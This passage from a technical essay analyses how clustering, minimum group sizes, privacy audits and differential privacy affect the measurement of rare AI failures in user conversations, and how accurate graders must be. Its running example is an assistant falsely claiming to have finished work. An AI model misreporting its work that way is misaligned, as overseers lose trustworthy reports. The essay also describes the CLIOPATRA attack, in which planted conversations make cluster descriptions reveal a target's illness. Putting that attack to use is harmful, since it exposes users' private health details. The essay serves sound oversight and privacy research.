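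A company can reduce these risks by keeping the same grader and prompt, and by running any replacement on some of the old conversations before switching. It can also compare rates within each type of task, so that a shift towards coding does not look like a change in the model. If people checked the flags every month, the confirmed cases in the worked example would rise from 90 to 180, and changes in the false-flag rate would no longer affect the comparison. Sensitivity would still have to stay constant, so the company would need new labelled examples of the failure from each model it released.

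## How minimum group sizes hide or distort rare patterns

A failure can be missing from Clio's results even when every summary describes it correctly. In dilution, the cases don't form their own cluster and end up in one about something else, so the published totals count them under the wrong description. In suppression, the cases do form a cluster, but Clio removes it from the displayed results because it is too small or contains private information.

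### Cases absorbed into a neighbouring cluster

Tamkin and colleagues base their cost estimate on 100,000 conversations in clusters that average 100 conversations each, which gives 1,000 clusters. A failure that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations would appear in about ten of the 100,000. Suppose the analyst clusters on what the assistant did, and all ten summaries mention that the assistant falsely claimed to have finished the work.

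K-means will give those ten summaries their own cluster only if this reduces the total squared distance more than using the cluster elsewhere. Dividing a cluster into groups of n₁ and n₂ summaries, whose centres are a distance D apart, reduces the total by:

n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × D²

Splitting a cluster in two reduces the total squared distance between summaries and their cluster centres. If D is the distance between the centres of the two parts, separating ten summaries from the other 90 in a cluster of 100 reduces the total by 9D², while splitting an ordinary cluster of 100 in half reduces it by 25D². For separating ten false claims to reduce the total as much as halving an ordinary cluster, their centre must be at least 1.67 times as far from the centre of the other 90 as the centres of the two halves are from each other. The false claims may not be that far away, because a summary of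 a false claim that work is finished can closely resemble a summary of a true one.

If the ten summaries stay in a cluster of 100, the cluster's title will probably not mention them. Sonnet writes the title from 50 random summaries, about five of which would describe false claims, and is instructed to reflect most of the summaries. It is also instructed to be specific about harm, so it could instead title the whole cluster as false claims of finished work, and an analyst would then count 100 cases rather than ten.

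A larger sample reduces dilution only if the number of clusters grows too. If a million conversations were still sorted into 1,000 clusters, the 100 false claims would make up a tenth of an average cluster, as before. With 10,000 clusters, they would be enough to fill an average one. Tamkin and colleagues do use more clusters for larger samples, but they keep the numbers secret, so outsiders can't tell how small a pattern can be and still get its own cluster.

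### How much detail survives clustering

Handa and colleagues tested this for Anthropic's Economic Index. In their main analysis, Claude matched individual conversations to nearly 20,000 work tasks. For the test, Clio clustered a separate sample of about 2.8 million conversations by the user's request, and Claude matched each whole cluster to a task. The researchers then compared the two methods on how common each task was, and did the same for occupations, which each include several tasks, and for broad categories of occupation.

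They repeated the comparison with clusters of different sizes. The table gives the lowest correlation at each level, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Level of detail | Pearson (compares the shares) | Spearman (compares the ranking) | Kendall (compares the ranking pair by pair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad occupational categories | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Occupations | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Tasks | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

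Even clusters of about 1,500 conversations reproduced the direct method's broad pattern across pay levels, with the most use in occupations whose median salary was between $50,000 and $125,000. But the clusters' ranking of individual tasks was only weakly related to the direct method's. Larger clusters also yielded fewer tasks per occupation, which is consistent with dilution.

Clustering does not explain all of the disagreement. Handa and colleagues point out that many tasks in the database are nearly the same, such as troubleshooting a network and doing initial debugging, and that one conversation can involve several tasks. The clustered sample also covered a longer period than the other, excluded conversations that Anthropic's safety systems flagged as abusive, and included conversations unrelated to work. The direct method makes mistakes too, especially with its most specific labels.

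Handa and colleagues conclude that clusters are a reliable substitute for individual conversations for broad questions, such as how AI use compares across occupational categories. A red-team finding is usually at least as narrow as a task, so agreement should be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

### Clusters below the minimum size

Clio's minimum group sizes keep it from exposing what Anthropic calls "low-frequency topics (which might be specific to individuals)". They can therefore hide rare failures too. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the values they used, but Handa and colleagues required at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. In August 2026, Anthropic said it planned to raise its minimums substantially for future studies with outside researchers. The examples below use minimums of 15 conversations and five accounts, and higher minimums would hide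 more.

The number of cases in a random sample varies by chance around N × p, where N is the sample size and p is the prevalence. For a rare failure, the chance of reaching a minimum of T conversations is approximately:

P(shown) = 1 − Σ e^(−Np) × (Np)^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to T − 1

| Prevalence | 100,000 conversations | 250,000 conversations | 1,000,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
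| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.02% | 27% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 8% |

The middle column roughly matches the size of each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot. The table assumes that all the cases are in one group and come from enough accounts, so the real chances are usually lower.

Splitting cases into smaller groups makes them much more likely to be hidden. If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain about 100 cases, well above the minimum group size. If the analyst split those cases by task and they were spread evenly over ten tasks, each task would have about ten cases and an 8% chance of reaching the minimum and being shown. On average, only 14 of the 100 cases would appear, and there would be a 42% chance that none did.

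Real breakdowns can be much finer. In the January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai. The ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations, so in a sample of a million, the other tasks would average at most about 250 each. If a failure occurred in 1% of those conversations, a typical task would have two or three cases. A breakdown by task could therefore hide most cases of a failure that isn't particularly rare.

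Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to show separately. This keeps their conversations in the results but can combine different activities. For example, merging nine false claims of finished work with eight honest reports of partial success would make a cluster of 17 and dilute the pattern of false claims.

### Patterns that only just pass

The minimum can also make a failure look too common. In a sample of 100,000, a failure with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 has about ten cases on average, so it appears only when chance produces at least 15. Averaged over the samples in which it appears, the count is:

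Np × P(at least T − 1 cases) / P(at least T cases) = 10 × 0.1355 / 0.0835 ≈ 16.2

The displayed prevalence is therefore 62% too high on average. This bias shrinks as the expected count rises. With 12.5 expected cases, the average displayed count is 16.9, or 35% too high, and with 25 expected cases it is less than 1% too high.

This can create false trends. Suppose a company analyses 100,000 conversations every month and the failure's prevalence never changes. On average, the failure would appear in the results one month a year, with about 16 cases, and look like a sudden outbreak. If the company changed the model in response, there would be a 92% chance that the cluster would be gone the next month, even if the change had done nothing.

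The company can avoid this by finding the pattern in one sample and measuring it in a new one. The second sample has to be large enough that the count will almost certainly pass the minimum. Otherwise the company would again see the count only when it happened to be high.

### Many cases from a few accounts

The minimum number of accounts creates a different bias, against failures concentrated in a few accounts. Suppose a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 100 cases of one failure from three accounts and 30 cases of another from 30 accounts. Clio would remove the more common failure, with a prevalence of 0.1%, and show the rarer one, with a prevalence of 0.03%.

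Requiring a minimum number of accounts per group undercounts misuse by a few persistent people, such as someone who has found a way around a safeguard and uses it every day. It can also hide failures that depend on a way of working that few people share. A larger sample doesn't help if no one else is affected, because it would only add more examples from the same few accounts.

The cases also appear all at once. If two more people each had one conversation with the first failure in the next sample, the displayed count would go from zero to 102, although the true count would have risen by only 2%.

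One person using five accounts could meet the minimum, while the same activity from one account would be hidden.

Handa and colleagues found that counting accounts instead of conversations made little difference to the shares of broad occupational categories. They had already excluded tasks with fewer than five accounts, so this result does not show that the account rule is harmless for rare failures. Anthropic's safety runs do not use the minimums, so its enforcement staff could find the 100 cases that a research run had removed.

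### Clusters removed for private content

Clio's automated audit deletes descriptions that could identify someone, but doesn't delete a description just because its subject is sensitive. In the examples that Tamkin and colleagues give the auditing model, a discussion of severe suicidal thoughts gets the best privacy score because it contains no identifying details. A request for help applying to a seafood restaurant in a named town gets a 2, low enough for deletion.

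Identifying details are probably more common in health, legal and personal conversations than in others, though. Someone asking about a medical or legal problem may mention a rare condition, an employer or a local court, while someone asking for help with a date-parsing bug usually doesn't. The prompts are meant to remove such details before the audit, but if some remain, the deletions would most affect failures in those areas, such as wrong advice about a drug or an invented legal deadline.

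If a company calculates prevalence from only the conversations that remain, the result for a rare failure is approximately:

displayed prevalence ≈ p × (1 − d₁) / (1 − d₀)

Here d₁ is the share of failing conversations the audit removes, and d₀ is the share of other conversations it removes. If both are 20%, the audit doesn't change the prevalence. But if a failure occurs in 0.5% of conversations and the audit removes 40% of those and 5% of the rest, the displayed prevalence is about 0.32%.

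The two shares could differ this much when the failure involves identifying information. For example, if a model invents a criminal record for a real politician, a useful description may need to identify the politician. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's privacy measures may prevent it from identifying some important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations.

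The automated audit may delete very little in practice. When Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy layers on 5,000 conversations, none of the final cluster descriptions scored low enough for deletion. Staff redacted or removed more in the 2026 pilot, but Anthropic's published percentages don't separate privacy from other reasons or break down the results by subject, so the size of the bias against health or legal failures is unknown.

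### Recovering the missing cases

Larger samples are the simplest remedy for the minimum number of conversations. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 15 cases, an analyst needs a sample with about 22 expected cases:

N ≈ 22 / p

The analyst would need about 220,000 conversations for a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000, and 2.2 million for one that occurs in 1 in 100,000. The larger run would cost about $1,070 at Clio's estimated 2024 rate. If Anthropic raised the minimum group size to 100 conversations, the analyst would need about 117 expected cases, or 11.7 million conversations for the rarer failure.

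A company can easily lose the benefit of a larger sample by dividing the results into smaller groups. Anthropic samples at a higher rate in the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, which lets it show how use changes from hour to hour. A failure with 7,200 sampled cases in a 30-day month would average ten an hour, so a minimum of 15 cases per hour would hide it in most hours.

Filtering before clustering mainly reduces dilution. The grader from the previous section's worked case would reduce a million conversations to about 1,090, of which 90 would be true cases. The share of true cases would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12. If Clio then made 30 clusters of about 36 conversations each, the true cases could fill two or three of them. With 100,000 conversations, the filter would find nine true cases, too few to meet the minimum even if they formed a cluster of their own.

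The best remedy for a known failure is to ask one fixed question about every conversation and publish the total number of "yes" answers before dividing them by task. In the earlier example, the total would include all 100 cases, even though each task had only about ten. The total must still meet both minimums, so 100 cases from only three accounts would stay hidden.

If a company publishes only the breakdown, it should also publish the number of conversations it suppressed. Let V be the number of visible "yes" answers and S the number of suppressed conversations. The share of the sample with a "yes" answer must then be in this range:

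V / N ≤ share ≤ (V + S) / N

Suppose a sample of a million conversations has 620 visible "yes" answers and 900 suppressed conversations. The share of "yes" answers is then between 0.062%, if none of the suppressed conversations was a "yes", and 0.152%, if all of them were. Without the suppressed total, an analyst would know only that each of 3,000 tasks could have up to 14 hidden cases, or 42,000 in all, which raises the upper limit to about 4.3%. That limit would be too low if the account rule had removed some groups, since those can be any size.

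These limits work for a fixed question but not for ordinary clusters, because diluted cases are in visible clusters about other subjects and so are counted in neither V nor S.

Anthropic's Economic Index data already include something close to a suppressed total. The *Data Documentation* for the January 2026 edition describes a "not_classified" category, which contains conversations removed for privacy and those that Claude could not classify. When the data combine tasks with another attribute, each task has its own "not_classified" group. An analyst could use these groups as S, but the limit would be higher than necessary because the groups also include conversations that no privacy rule removed.

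Sometimes an analyst can work out a suppressed number exactly. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Similarly, if a million conversations are each labelled "yes" or "no" and the company reports 999,990 as "no", the other ten must be "yes". Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

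A company that can't release a small total can still say which minimum the total failed to meet. If there were fewer than 15 "yes" answers in a million conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate of "yes" answers is about 22 per million, compared with 3 per million for a count of zero. This limit does not apply if the total failed only the minimum number of accounts, because three accounts could have produced hundreds of "yes" answers.

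## How well the privacy protections hold, and what stronger ones cost

Minimum group sizes and deleted clusters should stop anyone who reads the results from learning about a particular user, but they also make rare failures harder to count. Anthropic and outside researchers have tested whether these protections work, and Google has built an alternative with a mathematical privacy guarantee.

### Anthropic's own test

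Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained after each stage of Clio. To score it, they used the same kind of audit model that deletes revealing clusters, with the same scale:

| Score | Whom the text could identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A request to improve the user's own CV |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A request for a jingle for a named start-up |
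| 3 | A few thousand people | An email inviting family to visit the user in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Somebody, but only with a lot of extra context | A request for recipes to suit the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 5 | Nobody | A question about lists and sets in Python |

In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, about 10% of the raw transcripts scored 1 or 2. Summarising them reduced that share to about 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

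The final result is based on far fewer items than the other two, because each description covers a whole cluster. At 100 conversations per cluster, the average in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would produce 50 descriptions. By the 3/N rule, finding no revealing description among 50 means the true rate could still be as high as 6%. But the paper's list of datasets gives 25,000 conversations for this test, which would lower the limit to about 1%.

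The test also depends on the audit model's accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues checked the model on 1,237 examples and found it 98% accurate. They took the 607 harmless examples from real clusters and made the 630 revealing ones by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions. The result therefore shows that the model detects inserted details, but not that it would detect a combination of ordinary facts that points to one person. If the model also wrongly flagged 2% of harmless summaries, those false flags alone could account for the whole 1.5%.

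Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee for Clio. They say its detailed written descriptions make it difficult to apply standards such as differential privacy or k-anonymity, which requires each published record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. Instead, they rely on several imperfect layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses.

They concede that the layers might fail on the same material. Suppose the summariser, the titling model and the audit model each miss 5% of private details. About 1 detail in 8,000 gets through all three if their misses are independent, but 1 in 20 does if they all miss the same ones. All three are Claude models, so they may well miss the same details.

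The paper also acknowledges that totals can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. For example, a finding that speakers of one language often ask how to avoid tax could bring suspicion on all of them. In its 2026 threat model, Anthropic counts group findings as a privacy harm only when the group is small enough for the findings to expose its members. It leaves wider concerns to be considered when each study is approved.

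### Tests by outsiders

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the cluster descriptions it planned to publish. The team identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description included distinctive features of the software. Anthropic does not consider this a breach, since many unrelated people may use the same tool, but it plans to raise its minimum group sizes as a result. Staff had already reviewed these descriptions by hand, so the audit doesn't show how well Clio's automated layers work alone.

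*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured leaks by planting markers in 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. The markers were made-up email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases, and each conversation had a 60% chance of containing them. Mehta then searched the cluster summaries for exact copies.

The main test used a deliberately risky summariser that quoted sample conversations. The summaries for 50 of the 52 clusters containing markers (96%) leaked at least one marker, but only 51 of the 1,835 markers (2.8%) leaked.

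Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched the pattern of an email address, phone number, postcode or marker. Leaks fell to zero, but the size minimum removed 22 of the 54 published clusters. Those 22 held only about 7% of the markers, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. Removing them would barely change an overall total, but an analyst looking for small patterns would have 41% fewer clusters to examine.

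The zero leak rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter was set up to recognise the markers. Mehta also didn't test the two defences separately. Clio rephrases conversations instead of quoting them, so neither leak rate applies to it directly.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests attacks on a local copy of Clio, using synthetic medical conversations mixed into 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The hypothetical attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and can plant conversations designed to make a cluster description reveal the target's illness.

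With Claude models running the pipeline, the attacker named the right illness for 39 of 100 targets, compared with 22 when guessing from the known facts alone. With Qwen models, the attacker got 81 right. These totals include lucky guesses. When the attacker answered only if a description named an illness, they answered for 17% of targets with Claude and were right every time.

The attack worked less often in larger datasets. An attacker who knew five symptoms could answer for 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000, still without a mistake. Anthropic's pilot studies used about 250,000 conversations each, so the rate there would probably be below 2%, though not necessarily zero.

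Across four families of models, the audit flagged none of the 163 clusters in which the attack exposed an illness, even with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor. It gave more than half of these clusters a score of 5. The reasons given were that the descriptions named nobody and that age and gender were common details. Clio's own test used the same kind of auditor, so its clean result can't rule out leaks like these.

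Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its August 2026 threat model, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know the research question or the sampling dates in advance. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

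Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, could learn a study's design beforehand. They say the Imperial audit did not consider an attacker with that knowledge.

Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence. In the experiments, the data always included the target's conversation. If a real study sampled one conversation in 1,000, it would leave out the target's 99.9% of the time, however many conversations the attacker planted. That protection comes from the volume of Claude's traffic, not from Clio's four privacy layers.

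A count from a fixed question is safer than a cluster because it has no written description that could leak private details. Annamalai and colleagues think open-ended leaks are unlikely from OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use, which applies predefined labels and publishes only totals covering at least 100 users. But they warn that an attacker could plant conversations to push a small group over that minimum.

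Planted conversations can also distort a count without exposing anyone. If a sample of a million conversations contained 100 real cases of a failure, 100 planted cases would double the measured rate. Anthropic treats this as a threat to research integrity rather than privacy, and considers such an attack impractical for the same reasons.

### What noise does to a count

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the published results:

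P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, adding or removing one record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ (delta). This limit holds for every possible dataset, including one in which an attacker wrote all the other conversations.

To protect a count, a company adds random noise to it. If each user contributes at most c conversations, removing one user changes the count by at most c. The company can hide that change with Laplace noise of scale c/ε, which is usually small and becomes exponentially less likely as it gets larger. Its standard deviation is:

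√2 × c / ε

With c = 1 and ε = 1, the noise is typically about 1.4 conversations. The grader in the earlier worked case flagged 1,090 of a million conversations, and that number would vary by about 33 between samples by chance. The added noise would increase this uncertainty by about 0.1%. If each user could contribute ten conversations, the noise would be about 14, and the total uncertainty would rise from 33 to 36. Even an uncertainty of 36 is small compared with the roughly 1,000 false flags in the count.

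Naming a group costs more, because the name can reveal that somebody in the data discussed that subject. A group containing only one person's conversation must therefore almost never appear. Laplace noise exceeds a value t with probability ½e^(−εt), so if the company names only groups whose noisy count exceeds a minimum T, a group of one gets through with probability ½e^(−ε(T − 1)). Setting that equal to δ gives:

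T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the minimum group size is about 14 conversations, close to the 15 that Anthropic required in its first economic study. This assumes one conversation per user. If each user could contribute ten, possibly to ten different groups, the minimum would be about 155.

The company doesn't need a minimum group size if it lists the groups before looking at the data, because the list then reveals nothing about any user. In the earlier example of 100 false claims spread evenly over ten tasks, Clio's minimum would hide most of the tasks. With a task list fixed in advance, a differentially private release could show a count for every task, with a typical error of 1.4 on a true count of 10. If the task names came from the conversations, each task would have less than a 1% chance of appearing. Differential privacy therefore mainly makes it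 harder to name small groups found in the data, and barely changes a single total over a large sample.

Publishing more figures from the same conversations weakens the protection, because their values of ε add up. To publish totals for 20 failure patterns with a combined ε of 1, a company could give each an ε of 0.05. The noise in each total would then be about 28 conversations, which is under 3% of a total of 1,090 but larger than a total of 20.

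### Google's differentially private alternative

In *Urania*, Google researchers applied this kind of protection to cluster descriptions. Like Clio, their system summarises conversations and groups them by meaning. It adds noise when choosing the cluster centres and when counting each cluster's members, and drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds more noise and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the description, so that model never sees the conversations or their summaries.

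The researchers compared Urania's results with those of a simplified Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The table shows how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for building the keyword list, choosing the centres, counting the clusters and counting the keywords.

| Total ε | Topics also found | Approximate number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not given |
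| 17 | 72% | 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | Not given |
| 5 | 8% | 300 |

Even the strictest setting protects much less than the ε of 1 in the counting example, since one conversation can make a result up to about 148 times as likely. Reducing ε from 17 to 14 removed only 11% of the clusters but more than a third of the topics. The researchers suspect that the noisy clustering excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. An analyst therefore couldn't assume that a failure missing from the results was absent from the data.

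A language model acting as judge still preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the descriptions were useful. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, for example, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When the judge scored the two systems separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

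The fixed keywords cause a similar problem for red-team findings. If the list has no term for falsely claiming that work is finished, the descriptions are unlikely to mention such claims, however common they are.

Google's own leakage test is weak evidence of how much protection Urania adds. The test used a simple detector to predict whether a sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only 200 runs, that difference could be due to chance.

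The attack by Annamalai and colleagues was a harder test. When Claude models ran the pipeline, 100% of the attacker's confident answers were right against Clio, compared with 48% against Urania with ε = 25 and 65% with ε = 50. Urania's noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust the description. The researchers say such high values of ε would probably protect users too little in practice. One of them, Kairouz, also helped create Urania.

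Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so if someone has 20 conversations in the data, the limit on what the results reveal about them as a whole is 20 times looser in ε. Google has since used the system to analyse text prompts in a study of image generation, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

Breaking down a failure by task is even harder because most existing differentially private methods analyse each attribute separately, according to *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer method. A noisy total for coding conversations and another for false claims wouldn't show how many coding conversations contained a false claim. To count those, the analyst would need to make the combination its own category.

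### Analysis without consent

Even a system that leaked nothing would be open to the objection that companies shouldn't analyse private conversations without asking. Someone who tells an assistant about an illness wants help with it. If the company then has another model read the conversation for research, it uses the conversation for a purpose the user didn't choose, even if it publishes only a total. Differential privacy doesn't address this objection, because it limits only what the published results reveal.

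Mehta warns that people may also avoid seeking help with subjects such as domestic violence or immigration law if they fear their questions will appear in published analyses, even as part of a total. Mehta recommends letting users opt out. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find Clio invasive and trust AI assistants less as a result.

Anthropic answers partly that the analysis is limited. Its privacy policy permits aggregate analysis, and it tells users on its help page that research with Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and looks only for broad patterns. Tamkin and colleagues add that the company has disclosed how the system works, consulted civil society groups, and published findings that could help its competitors. In 2026, Anthropic argued that sharing no usage data would leave the world "navigating this technological change blind". Google's image-generation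 study also emphasizes that Google restricts access to user data, especially images.

These answers deal with secrecy, leaks and public benefit, but they don't show that users consented. A company can state in its privacy policy what it may do with users' conversations without asking them whether they agree to this particular use.

Companies sometimes ask people for consent. Anthropic's privacy policy for interview studies lists consent, where the company has requested it, as one legal basis for using participants' data. For the coding part of the 2026 pilot, Anthropic sampled only consumer users who had let it use their data to improve its models, although that is not the same as agreeing to outside research.

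Asking everyone for permission would leave the people who refuse out of the sample. If they accounted for 20% of conversations and had failures twice as often as everyone else, the company might report a rate of 0.1% when the true rate was 0.12%. That error is small compared with the elevenfold overcount from false flags in the worked case. Unless the people who refuse are very different from everyone else, the loss of accuracy is a weak reason not to ask for permission.

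## Prevalence figures published so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published prevalence figures from private conversations. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group describe their method in enough detail for a reader to work out how accurate their grader had to be.

### The disempowerment study

The researchers studied how often a conversation with Claude could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call any of these outcomes disempowerment.

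One study used a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent, leaving 110,233 (7.35%). Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three scales cover kinds of distortion, and four cover circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability.

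Anthropic's announcement gives the rates for each level:

| Potential for | What "severe" means | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value-judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
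| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 50 |

These averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on healthcare and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations.

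The choice of denominator also affects how alarming the rates seem. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* doubted that the rate conveyed much on its own, and thought a human adviser would be doing well to undermine the reasoning of fewer than 10 people in 10,000. But all of those people would be seeking advice, while many of the conversations in the study involved none. The 8% for relationships is a better comparison, although it includes moderate cases.

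Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The estimate assumes that other products resemble Claude.ai, but the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies because the companies' models behave differently and attract different users.

### Potential and confirmed harm

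A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards, so the study mainly measures whether a conversation had the potential to lead to disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how they understand their illness, which could disempower them, but a good doctor doesn't use this power to harm them.

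Opus 4.5 also checked conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential for signs that disempowerment had occurred, which the paper calls actualised disempowerment. Signs of reality distortion included users acting on false beliefs that Claude had supported. Signs of action distortion included users regretting a message Claude had drafted for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

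Opus 4.5 found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). These were roughly 10% and 2%, respectively, of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for the same kind of distortion. It found no actualised value-judgement distortion.

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That would be right if nearly all the flags were correct, but there is little evidence that they were. The researchers adjusted the prompts until the output matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that a grader prone to false alarms would have produced many false flags in the larger dataset those examples came from. This is some reassurance that the grader isn't often wrong, but even a grader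 that wrongly flagged only 1 conversation in 10,000 would produce about 150 false flags in the main sample.

### How accurate the grader had to be

The figure of 1 in 6,000 for severe action distortion represents about 250 conversations. Sampling error is small, with a 95% range of about 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 6,800, but labelling mistakes could change the figure much more.

If more than half of the 250 are true cases, the whole pipeline wrongly flagged fewer than 125 of nearly 1.5 million conversations, which is a specificity above 99.992%. The screen does much of this work, since Opus 4.5 could not flag a conversation that Haiku had already removed. Among the 110,233 that remained, Opus 4.5 needed a specificity of about 99.89%. The other two kinds of distortion are more common, so their requirements are less strict:

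| Severe potential for | Approximate conversations flagged | Specificity needed over all traffic | Specificity needed after the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1,150 | 99.96% | 99.5% |
| Value-judgement distortion | 710 | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| Action distortion | 250 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

At these levels, half the flags would be correct. For 90% of the action-distortion flags to be correct, Opus 4.5 would need a specificity of about 99.98% after the screen.

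To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person in 260 cases (74%), was one level off in 77, and was further off in 13. The conversations came from users who had sent feedback, and the researchers chose many that an early version of the grader had rated severe. They were therefore probably harder to rate than ordinary traffic, where the correct answer is "none" far more often.

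The sample of ratings was also far too small to confirm a specificity of 99.89%. Only 50 of the ratings concerned action distortion, which the paper describes as a more challenging scale than most. Even if none of those 50 conversations were severe cases and Opus 4.5 had rated none of them severe, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%.

The main sample sets a much tighter limit on specificity. Opus 4.5 rated only about 250 of the 110,233 conversations as severe for action distortion, so its specificity must be at least 99.77%, even if all of those ratings were wrong. Whether most of the 250 are true cases depends on where the specificity lies between 99.77% and 100%, which the validation can't determine.

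The most likely false flags are moderate cases that Opus 4.5 rated one level too high. There are about 50 moderate cases of action distortion for every severe one, so rating 1% of the moderate cases as severe would produce about half of the 250. In the validation, 22% of Opus 4.5's ratings were one level off, and the published accuracy figures don't separate ratings that were too high from those that were too low. Such mistakes would make the severe figure unreliable, though the misrated conversations would still show a moderate problem.

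The combined figure for moderate and severe action distortion, about 1 in 114 conversations, is easier to support. Most of those flags would be correct if Opus 4.5's specificity on the conversations left after the screen was above about 94%. Classifying all 50 of 50 non-cases correctly would barely be enough to show that.

There is direct evidence of false flags on another scale, authority projection, which measures whether the user treats the AI as someone with superior judgement or power. This was among the scales on which Opus 4.5 agreed best with the human labels. But when Sharma and colleagues clustered 539 conversations with moderate or severe ratings, the second most common relationship was one in which the user claimed authority over Claude, for example by requiring it to call them "Master". This is the reverse of authority projection. Another cluster included comments such as "Problem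 solved, my master" in computer code. The comparison with human labels had not revealed these mistakes, probably because so few of its 50 conversations were of this kind.

The screen causes an error in the opposite direction. In a test on 5,000 feedback conversations, it removed 11.7% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. If it removed the same share of conversations with severe action distortion from ordinary traffic, the corrected rate would be about 1 in 5,300 instead of 1 in 6,000. This correction assumes that Opus 4.5's ratings are correct. Feedback conversations also differ from ordinary ones, as about 22% of them passed the screen, three times the share in the main sample.

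Reading some of the flagged conversations would have been the most useful check. If people read 100 of the 250 and judged 70 to be true cases, the precision would be roughly 60% to 78%. Anthropic did not view user data without permission for this study, so no one could read flagged conversations from the main sample. But the researchers also graded more than 500,000 feedback conversations that they were allowed to read. At a rate of 1 in 6,000, these would contain about 80 severe ratings for action distortion, and probably more because feedback over-represents problems. People could have checked all of these in a few days.

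Sharma and colleagues warn that their results offer a broad understanding of patterns, not "high-precision estimates". The differences between subjects are the most reliable finding, because labelling mistakes could explain the gap between relationships and software only if they were far more common in one subject than in the other. The rates for severe cases are better read as rough orders of magnitude, and the rate for action distortion could be well below 1 in 6,000.

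### The rise during 2025

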